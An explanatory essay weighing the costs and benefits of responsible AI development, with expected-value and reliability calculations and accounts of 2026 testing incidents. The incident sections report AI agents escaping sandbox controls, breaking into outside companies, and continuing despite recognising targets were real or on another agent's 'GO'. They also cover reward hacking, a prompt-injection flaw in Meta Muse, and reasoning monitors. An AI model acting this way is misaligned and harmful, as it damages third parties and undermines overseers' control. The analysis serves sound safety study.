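# Benefits and Costs of Responsible AI Development: Why AI Systems Must Be Safe and Secure to Deliver Value

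## The argument and where it comes from

Responsible AI development means building AI systems so that the risk of their harming anyone stays acceptably low. Developers who work this way test their systems, limit what the systems can do and who can use them, and accept that some should be released late or not at all. This takes money and time. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and who would have suffered that harm.

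Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, make the argument in economic terms. To have high expected value for users and society, they wrote, AI systems must be safe, which means that they reliably work as intended, and secure, which means that people have little scope to misuse or subvert them. Systems should also not create "structural risks", which are harms that come from how a technology changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse. All three worked at OpenAI, and most of their paper is about how competition can push companies to skimp on safety and how companies might cooperate to avoid that. They start with the claim about value because a race that sacrifices safety destroys value only if safety creates it.

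OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), the announcement accompanying the paper, illustrates the same idea with a car, since few people would pay much for one whose brakes don't work. Few AI systems are so plainly broken, however. Most work most of the time, and it is hard to estimate the losses when they fail.

The question became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks without human supervision, hacked the software platform Hugging Face, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). In September, the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic called for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, it could advance faster than developers' ability to control it.

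### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take an invented case. A pharmacy uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, and the system saves $1,000 of staff time a day. On one day in a hundred it misses a bad combination, and the injury that follows costs $20,000. A normal day is then worth $1,000 and a bad day −$19,000, so the expected value of a day's use is:

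0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × (−$19,000) = $800

Now suppose the injury costs $200,000 because the patient never fully recovers. The system still works on 99 days out of 100, but using it now loses $1,000 a day on average. This is why Askell and colleagues hold that the greater the possible harm, the more it matters that a system stays safe in a wide range of conditions.

Because the claim is about averages, a run of good luck doesn't refute it. A pharmacy that uses the more dangerous system for 30 days has about a 74 percent chance of seeing no injuries, and its owner may well conclude that the system is worth $1,000 a day. The claim also doesn't require perfection. In the milder version of the case, the system fails just as often and is still worth having, so "safe" has to mean safe enough for the stakes. Safety doesn't guarantee value, because a system can work as intended, resist every attempt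 at misuse and still do nothing anyone wants.

### What a responsible developer does

Askell and colleagues describe a responsible developer as one that tests a system's safety and security while building it and evaluates its likely social impact before releasing it. The developer is also willing to delay the release until it has established that the system doesn't endanger consumers or the public, and to abandon research projects that fail to meet a high safety standard. A company may never need to do either. But if it would release a system whatever the tests showed, the tests might help it fix faults, but they couldn't prevent a bad release. OpenAI's leaders have since said they would hold back in the most extreme case. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather forgo superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human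 ability, than let humanity lose control of its future.

Askell and colleagues consider a system responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable, given how severe the harms would be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. In a footnote, they add that the risk of irreversible catastrophe must generally be very low, whether from an accident, misuse or the system's effect on society. They connect this to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle."

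The requirement of evidence matters even when nothing goes wrong. In one hypothetical case in its announcement, OpenAI describes a company that rushes to release an image recognition model after limited in-house tests because it fears that a competitor will get there first. Even if the model turns out to be fine, the company has fallen short because it was guessing. In another case, a company sells drone software with a failure rate that satisfies the regulator, but knows that the feature meant to explain the drones' decisions is misleading. That company has obeyed the rules while withholding the information people would need to judge the risk.

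The standard sets no numerical threshold and gives no procedure for finding out what most people would tolerate, and the people who would tolerate a risk may not be the ones who bear it. Its wording is also somewhat inconsistent. Tolerable risk has to be the working test, because a developer who waited until a system posed no risk would never release anything useful, including cars.

Deciding what counts as acceptable evidence is harder still. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, wrote that the main risks were poorly understood, so premature rules or standards could needlessly obstruct progress, but waiting for mature research, which could easily take decades, might mean living with high risk. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. Under that approach,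 a developer can act responsibly on evidence that would seem thin to a nuclear power operator, whose industry conducts regular and extensive risk assessments. That seems reasonable for moderate harms, but much less reassuring for irreversible ones, because revising the commitments afterwards would not undo the harm.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility comes in degrees but treat it as a yes-or-no matter. This simplification suits their model, in which companies are players in a game who either cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, or defect. It is less suited to weighing benefits against costs. A developer planning tests has to decide how many to run and for how long, and can't tell from the word "responsibly" whether six weeks is enough.

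### Where a developer can hold back

A developer can hold back by delaying a release or by stopping earlier. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held back or promised to do so at every main stage of a model's life cycle.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the early phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company delayed it mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment, the fit between its behavior and what people want from it. No security incident had forced the delay.

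A company can use a newly trained model internally before releasing it to customers, for instance to help design its successor. Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. Internal use can cause harm outside the company. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, the trouble with OpenAI's agents in July arose during cybersecurity evaluations. Delaying the sale of a product would therefore not have prevented it.

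The next stage is restricted release, in which the developer gives the model to selected users or widens access in steps. Anthropic limited its Mythos model this way earlier in 2026 because it judged that the model posed unusual cybersecurity threats, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The last stage is general release, when any customer can have access. By the end of November, Anthropic had also paused general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

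The earlier a developer stops, the more kinds of harm it rules out. Before a model is trained, nobody can steal, misuse or test it, so a developer that delays training has to rely on lessons from earlier models. Amodei gives this as his reason for thinking a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. He writes that studying their alignment to prepare for later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei now wants the law to require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, before training it or using it internally. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as sale.

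### Who gains and who loses

Askell and colleagues say an AI system can harm or benefit the company that develops it, the people who use it, and members of the public affected by its use. In the invented case, the pharmacy is the user, its patients are members of the public, and the developer is whoever sold the software. If no court or regulator intervenes, the injured patient bears the $200,000. The pharmacy saves $1,000 a day and the developer has made a sale, but the three parties together lose $1,000 a day.

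Real cases can follow the same pattern. Courts and other agencies buy software that estimates the risk of freeing a defendant before trial, and if the software is biased, the bias is more likely to hurt the defendant than the buyer.

The original claim is about value "for users and society", not the developer's profits, so it could be true even if responsible development lost a company money. Askell and colleagues expect that responsible development will cost companies something, and that they may never recover it through higher sales or fewer lawsuits.

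### The argument as four premises

Askell and colleagues don't set the argument out step by step, but it comes to this:

1. AI systems that fail, or that people misuse, cause losses.
2. These losses can outweigh the benefits of the systems.
3. Care in development makes the losses rarer or smaller.
4. That care costs less than the losses it prevents.

If all four hold, AI systems are worth more to the three parties taken together when developers build them with care.

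Premise 1 is hardly controversial. By 2019, Askell and colleagues could already cite systems that had learned biases from their data and distorted decisions about credit and criminal justice. They also mention the autopilot functions in some cars, which reduced some driving risks but created new kinds.

That mixed record is a reminder that premise 2 is only about what can happen, and opponents of a slowdown doubt that it happens as often as developers fear. *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build*, a 2026 column in The Blaze, cites GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI held back in 2019 over worries about fake news, impersonation and spam. The columnist observes that GPT-2 did not destroy civilization and looks primitive today. This is a fair warning against taking forecasts of harm on trust, but it is a weak test of OpenAI's forecast, because civilization's survival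 doesn't show whether GPT-2 would have increased spam.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends premise 3 by arguing that developers can change the odds of an AI disaster, which some people treat as fixed. He says the odds depend on what safeguards developers install, how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

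In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build the next systems safely, or of how Amodei would find out if it couldn't. Premise 3 survives this objection, since it requires only that care helps, but the standard of tolerable risk may still not be met. Care that cut the chance of a catastrophe from one in ten to one in twenty would help enormously and still leave a risk far above "very low", in which case abandonment would be the only responsible choice.

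Premise 4 is the most disputed, and the pharmacy example shows why. Suppose that extra testing, at $300 a day, would cut missed combinations from one day in a hundred to one in a thousand. If an injury costs $200,000, the testing prevents $1,800 of expected harm a day and is worth buying. If an injury costs $20,000, the same testing at the same price prevents only $180 a day and isn't worth buying.

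Much of the dispute over slowing AI down has this form. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expected AI to resemble electricity or the internet in being transformative but slow to spread and open to human control. If that is right, they argued, drastic measures designed for a superintelligence that people can barely control would make things much worse. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, starts from the opposite estimate of the danger. He considers a slowdown insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

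The drawbacks of caution are no easier to agree on than the harm. Delaying a system withholds the good it would have done, and Amodei, who is asking for delay, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* mentions some critics' worry that the rules Amodei wants would reduce competition by securing Anthropic's lead and holding back smaller rivals. That could well happen, but it is an objection to particular rules, and a developer can test a model or delay its release for another month without any rule.

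## What "safe" and "secure" mean

Askell and colleagues call a system safe if it reliably works as intended, which means it has to do the right thing and do it consistently. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an AI agent in a boat-racing game that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The agent behaved very reliably, but not as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent raises its training score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

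Safety also differs from capability, which is what a system can do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised computer infrastructure during a hacking test. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. A model's safety therefore depends partly on the system it runs in. Capability affects how bad a failure can be. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents no worse aligned than OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

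Alignment helps make a system safe but doesn't guarantee safety. A well-aligned model can still do damage if someone tells it that a real company's computers are part of a simulation. And a developer may catch a badly aligned model before it harms anyone. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the test in which the agents breached Hugging Face, but it says its current monitoring system, which checks models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

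Security is about people with bad intentions. Developers have to protect a system from attackers, who may steal it or make it work against its own users. They also have to protect the public from misuse, when someone uses a working system to cause harm. Theft can lead to misuse, because a thief with a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

People can misuse a system that has no faults. Mythos worried Anthropic because it was, in the company's words, "strikingly capable" at hacking (Fortune, 2026). A model that gets better at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so a developer can make a system less secure by improving it.

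Some writers count protection against misuse as part of safety, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Distinguishing safety from security still helps developers decide what to fix, because removing a system's errors won't stop a criminal from misusing it.

### Passing one test and failing another

Meta's assistant Muse, which carries out tasks in its users' online accounts, shows how a system can be safe without being secure. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, security researchers found that an attacker could have used a specially made web page to read a user's private conversations and change what the assistant had stored about that person. Muse could have had these flaws even if it did every task its users gave it perfectly. Meta fixed the flaws before the researchers published them, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited them.

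The pharmacy's prescription checker could have the opposite problem. Suppose it runs on a computer with no network connection, and only the pharmacist knows the password. Outsiders can't reach it, and the pharmacist could do little harm with it, but it still misses a dangerous combination of drugs one day in a hundred. If each injury costs $200,000, the checker is secure but not safe.

A system can be both safe and secure and still leave people worse off. For example, police might lawfully use face recognition cameras that never misidentify anyone and that no outsider can break into. People may still stay away from protests because they know the cameras will recognize them.

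Harms like this are structural risks. Askell and colleagues take the term from a 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Askell and colleagues use "accident" only for technical accidents and "misuse" only for direct misapplication of a system. Their examples of structural risk are joblessness, military conflict and threats to political and social institutions.

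The category is so broad that it is hard to work with. A developer can count wrong answers or close a criminal's account, but no test before release will show how many jobs a product will eliminate. Those job losses may also mean lower prices for everyone else. Structural pressures can also lead to ordinary accidents. For example, a company in a hurry might miss a technical fault that then causes a disaster. Amodei thinks a commercial race to the bottom can make both loss of control and misuse more serious risks.

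### The breaches of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organizations' systems during tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model could be. They often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have, because these would hide what the model can do.

The most serious case was OpenAI's. In July several of its models, mainly one built only for internal research, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They were working on a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they began looking for answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI, the agents left one another messages, divided up the work and broke into the company's own research systems. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and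 into Hugging Face, where they obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Most of the agents already had the correct answers by then, and the break-ins did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face and the Modal customer were the outside victims. OpenAI also harmed itself and had to quarantine the main model and delay training runs. It reported no effect on its own customers' data, and Amodei described the economic damage as minimal.

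Safety clearly failed, because the agents' actions conflicted with the goals of the tasks OpenAI had set. Staff had also missed a warning. One team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know the board existed.

It is less obvious whether security failed, since no outsider had stolen or hijacked the models. But the agents did take orders from one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. If a criminal had posted that message, we would call it subversion, and the word seems to apply even though the sender was a machine. On that view, both safety and security failed in some of the agents, though others refused to join in.

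Most of the other breaches happened in tests by Irregular, a company that checks models for several developers before release. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that its engineers invented a company for one test without noticing that the name matched a real internet domain, and that the test environment had internet access by mistake. A few models targeted the real domain. Irregular blames human error. It also says that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete such tests, and these short deadlines probably contributed to the mistakes.

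Anthropic found its cases by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three models, all of which had instructions saying that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They behaved quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four separate runs, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data from a working database. In every run its written reasoning eventually recognized that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
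- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. Early on, its reasoning had noted that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it talked itself out of that possibility.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

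The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search, covering 481 million transcripts, found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the research model, which had false information and stopped when it worked out the truth, but it fits Opus 4.7 much less well. The diagnosis doesn't matter under the definition of safety, because the model and its test environment together did something that nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intended. The models remained secure in Askell and colleagues' sense, since nobody had misused or subverted them. The victims'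 own security did fail, and some of them had weak passwords.

Meta's case looks similar, although the company has said less about it. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability in an outside service that Meta did not name. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model also changed the victim's internal system. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Safety failed here too, but Meta's statement does not make clear whether the model kept going after signs that its target was real.

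Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials found in a public repository in the other two. Google said that the model stopped each time it determined that the company was real. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) says that, according to Google, the companies suffered no damage and the behavior wasn't misalignment. Nobody had subverted Gemini, so if this was a failure, it was a failure of safety alone.

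Irregular says its customers' disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, which began with a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, complained that nothing in Irregular's post "is falsifiable by an outside reader." ComplexDiscovery argues that the incidents across the industry involved several distinct kinds of failure. That seems right based on the companies' own accounts, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, while the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that someone had left open.

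The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that uses less precise terms. Its *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a "malfunction" caused by badly configured test environments. Its *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) uses the same word for a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise through which attackers could steal emails, calendars and documents. Askell and colleagues would call the first a safety problem and the second a security problem.

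The monitor's summary of the Anthropic case is AI-generated, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents should not be taken as the OECD's official views, so its entries are weak evidence of how governments use these words. A single word for both kinds of case may be enough for counting harms, but it is less useful for preventing them, because Google had to close a hole that outsiders could attack, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had to correct their own mistake.

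### Whose intention, and how reliably

Google's case raises the question of whose intention counts when a system works "as intended". Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini "acted appropriately", according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, disagreed, saying models were going beyond what they should do and carrying out actual cyberattacks. Adkins was judging Gemini by what its developer wanted, which was for it to stop when it recognized a real company, but it had already broken in by then.

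Google compared the episode to a "bug bounty" program, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems and pays those who report them. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited anyone. Google learned of the break-ins only at the end of July and told the public in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Intentions can also be unclear when only one party is involved. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) recounts that the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6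 Sol, which used credentials that another developer's agent had exposed, opened accounts with outside services and made attack code reachable from the public internet. There is no evidence that any outside system picked up the code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions in the institute's testing.

The institute judged GPT-5.6 Sol by what the testers had meant, and considered its actions unsanctioned. Nobody had told the model not to open accounts, so one could argue that it was safe if safety meant obeying instructions. Judging by intent is the better standard, since nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do, but it is harder to test because the testers first have to work out what they meant.

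The developer, the user and the public may also want different things. Microsoft has warned that its customers could use face recognition to suppress political speech, an example that Askell and colleagues discuss. If a developer built the software for that purpose and a government used it that way, it would work as both intended, so it would be safe on a literal reading of the definition. It would count as open to misuse only if the public had some say in what misuse is.

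It seems most sensible to judge safety by what the developer has promised and what the user has asked for, within the limits set by everyone else's rights. Askell and colleagues' standard for responsible development suggests a similar approach, because it depends on which risks most people would tolerate. By this measure, Gemini's break-ins were safety failures even if the model behaved as well as Google could have hoped, because the three companies had never agreed to take part.

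"Reliably" is no more precise. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic initially found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so even failures this rare will happen eventually, although most products with that record would count as very reliable.

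## How often a system can fail and still be worth using

Whether one failure in 23,500 runs is too many depends on what a failure costs and what a success is worth. Suppose a system produces a benefit V each time it works, causes a loss L each time it fails, and fails with probability p. The expected value of using it once is:

(1 − p) × V − p × L

The average gain per use is positive only when the probability of failure, p, is below V / (V + L), where V is the value of a success and L is the loss from a failure. This threshold is the break-even failure probability. If a success is worth $10 and a failure costs $990, it is 10 / (10 + 990), or 1 percent. A system that fails once in 200 uses then gains $5 per use on average, and one that fails once in 50 loses $10.

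In the pharmacy, a normal day is worth $1,000 and a bad day loses $19,000, so the prescription checker can fail on up to 5 percent of days and still be worth using. If a bad day instead causes the $200,000 injury, the limit drops to 0.5 percent, half the checker's actual failure rate. The same calculation applies to Anthropic's test runs. If each run was worth $100, the testing paid off unless the average break-in cost Anthropic and its victims more than about $2.35 million.

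Both V and L depend on what people would do without the system. A pharmacist working alone also misses some dangerous combinations, and injuries that would have happened anyway don't count against the checker.

L is also an average, and a few terrible failures can account for most of it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and some are catastrophic. Suppose that out of every 1,000 failures, 999 cost $10 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,010, so a system whose successes are worth $10 each must fail less than about 1 percent of the time to be worth using. But someone who had seen only a few hundred failures, all costing $10, would put the average at $10 and accept a system that failed almost half the time.

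Safety scores can hide this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a score that weights a task's worst violation at 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. A high-severity violation therefore counts four times as much as a low-severity one, though it might cost 100,000 times as much.

### Misuse and unusual conditions

Misuse needs a term of its own, because a system may be working perfectly when a criminal uses it. If m is the chance that someone misuses the system on a given occasion and M is the harm that follows, the expected value falls by m × M, and the limit on failures becomes:

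(V − m × M) / (V + L)

Suppose one use in a million is a misuse that does $5 million of harm. This lowers the average value of a use by $5, which in the $10 example halves the tolerable failure rate to 0.5 percent. If the harm is $10 million, the average value falls to zero, and even a system that never fails isn't worth releasing. The probability of misuse, m, is also less stable than the probability of failure, p, because a criminal who finds a method that works will use it again and tell others.

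Unusual conditions matter more as the possible loss grows. Suppose a system operates in ordinary conditions in 99 percent of uses and fails in 0.1 percent of those. In the other 1 percent, conditions are unusual and it fails half the time. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6 percent, which is low enough if a failure costs $990. If a failure costs $10,000, the limit is about 0.1 percent. The unusual cases alone contribute 0.5 percent, so the system would exceed that limit even if it never failed in ordinary conditions.

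If a failure causes a loss of $1 million, the system is worth using only if it fails less than about once in 100,000 uses. A system that always fails in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 uses is therefore not worth using. This supports Askell and colleagues' claim that more dangerous systems have to be safe in a wider range of conditions. Testing is also expensive, because a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, and the trials have to resemble the conditions in which the system will be used.

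### Errors in long tasks

If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9 percent per step, it will succeed about 90 percent of the time. To keep the failure rate for the whole task within a 1 percent limit, the agent could make a mistake on only about one step in 10,000.

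Researchers estimate a "time horizon" to track how an AI agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the method on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each agent six times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the experts needed. The 50 percent horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the agent may finish much faster than a person would.

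If nobody checks the work, an agent that succeeds half the time is worth using only when a failure does less harm than a success does good. At 80 percent success, a failure can do up to four times as much harm as a success does good, and at 99 percent, up to 99 times as much. For dangerous work, the time horizon that matters is therefore the one at a success rate of 99 percent or higher, which METR doesn't report. Measuring it would require adding many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

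One way to estimate how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate is to assume that the risk of failure stays constant throughout the task. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this to radioactive decay. The agent's half-life is its 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On that assumption, the 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

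Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, fits the prediction well, with a 50 percent horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from later that year, does not fit it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50 percent horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon as only 27 minutes. A constant risk would have put the 80 percent horizon at about an hour and a half.

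Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. For a given 50 percent horizon, a declining risk makes an agent less reliable on short tasks than a constant risk would, because more of the failures come early. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an estimate by Hamilton of how steep the decline is for the best models. At the steep end of Hamilton's range, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of about 30 seconds, compared with nearly nine minutes if the risk were constant. The 30-second figure should not be taken literally, because it extrapolates a curve far beyond the success rates the curve was meant to describe.

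*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also shows that horizon curves can't establish that the risk declines during a run. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, averaging them produces the same shape even when the risk within each task never changes. Supervisors should watch the start of a run most closely if the risk declines, but should choose more carefully which tasks to hand over if the tasks differ in risk. Running the same agent on the same task many times can help distinguish the two explanations.

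The 37 percent figure also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake, though many agents do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the horizon, attributes the horizon's growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that didn't reason before answering. A model that did reason was still fairly accurate after 100 turns.

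### How reliable agents are now

Time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, have grown very quickly. In May 2026, METR began warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results for public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons had been doubling every four months on METR's earlier tasks. The article also reports that the update, which added much longer tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially. Models did less well at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

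The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half.

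Agents do worse on ordinary work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent, up from 13. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

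In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such figures to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, though Naam adjusted the OpenAI estimate in the agents' favor to account for vague or impossible requests. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about four hours in early 2026.

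Part of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. Its experts were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so they took longer than a company's own staff would. A task that takes staff 16 minutes might be much longer by METR's measure. Even so, the agents seem less dependable on messy work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

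### Why copies fail together

A company might make up for an unreliable agent by running several copies and counting the job as done if any of them succeeds. This works well if the copies fail independently. For example, three copies that each fail half the time would all fail on only one task in eight.

METR's results for GPT-5 show why running several copies of an agent helps less in practice. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a single run fails on half of all tasks. But three runs all fail on about 37 percent of tasks, three times the 12.5 percent expected if the runs failed independently. Adding more copies would never bring that figure below a third, because the agent fails every time on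 that share of the tasks.

Copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls it "certainly wrong" to treat an agent's runs as independent, and one of its statistical models includes a term for the correlation between runs on the same task.

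If 10,000 pharmacies use the same prescription checker and it can't detect one dangerous drug combination, it will miss that combination in all of them. The expected number of injuries is no higher than if the failures were scattered, and if each injury costs the same, the break-even point doesn't change. But many injuries at once can overwhelm hospitals or use up the supply of an antidote, and then each injury costs more. An attacker who finds a way to subvert one copy can also subvert the rest.

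### Whether systems "must" be safe

Askell and colleagues wrote that AI systems "must" be safe to have high expected value. Yet OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, even though its models still make many mistakes.

Many of these mistakes do almost no harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday message and dislikes the result has lost a few seconds. If a good message is worth $2 and a bad one wastes 50 cents' worth of time, the chatbot is worth using as long as it fails less than 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of the tasks that involve writing code to run models for users, but giving them such a task is still worthwhile if the gain from a success is more than three times the loss from a failure.

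So the title's "must" is too strong if it means people get nothing from unreliable systems. It is more accurate where failures are expensive. Cutting the chatbot's failure rate by one percentage point adds 2.5 cents to the value of each message. When a success is worth $10 and a failure costs $990, the same improvement adds $10 to the value of each use, as much as a success is worth.

Another reason the birthday message is an easy case is that the user can see at once whether it is good. A wrong dose or a false legal citation may look correct, so the user has to check it.

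### What checking can and can't do

Let c be the cost of checking one output and s the share of errors that the check catches. If a caught error does no harm beyond wasting the attempt, the expected value of a use is:

(1 − p) × V − p × (1 − s) × L − c

The break-even failure probability is then (V − c) / (V + (1 − s) × L). With V at $10 and L at $990, it works out as follows:

| Cost of checking | Share of errors caught | Highest tolerable failure rate |
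| --- | --- | --- |
| No checking | None | 1% |
| $2 | 50% | 1.6% |
| $2 | 90% | 7.3% |
| $2 | 99% | 40% |
| $9 | 90% | 0.9% |

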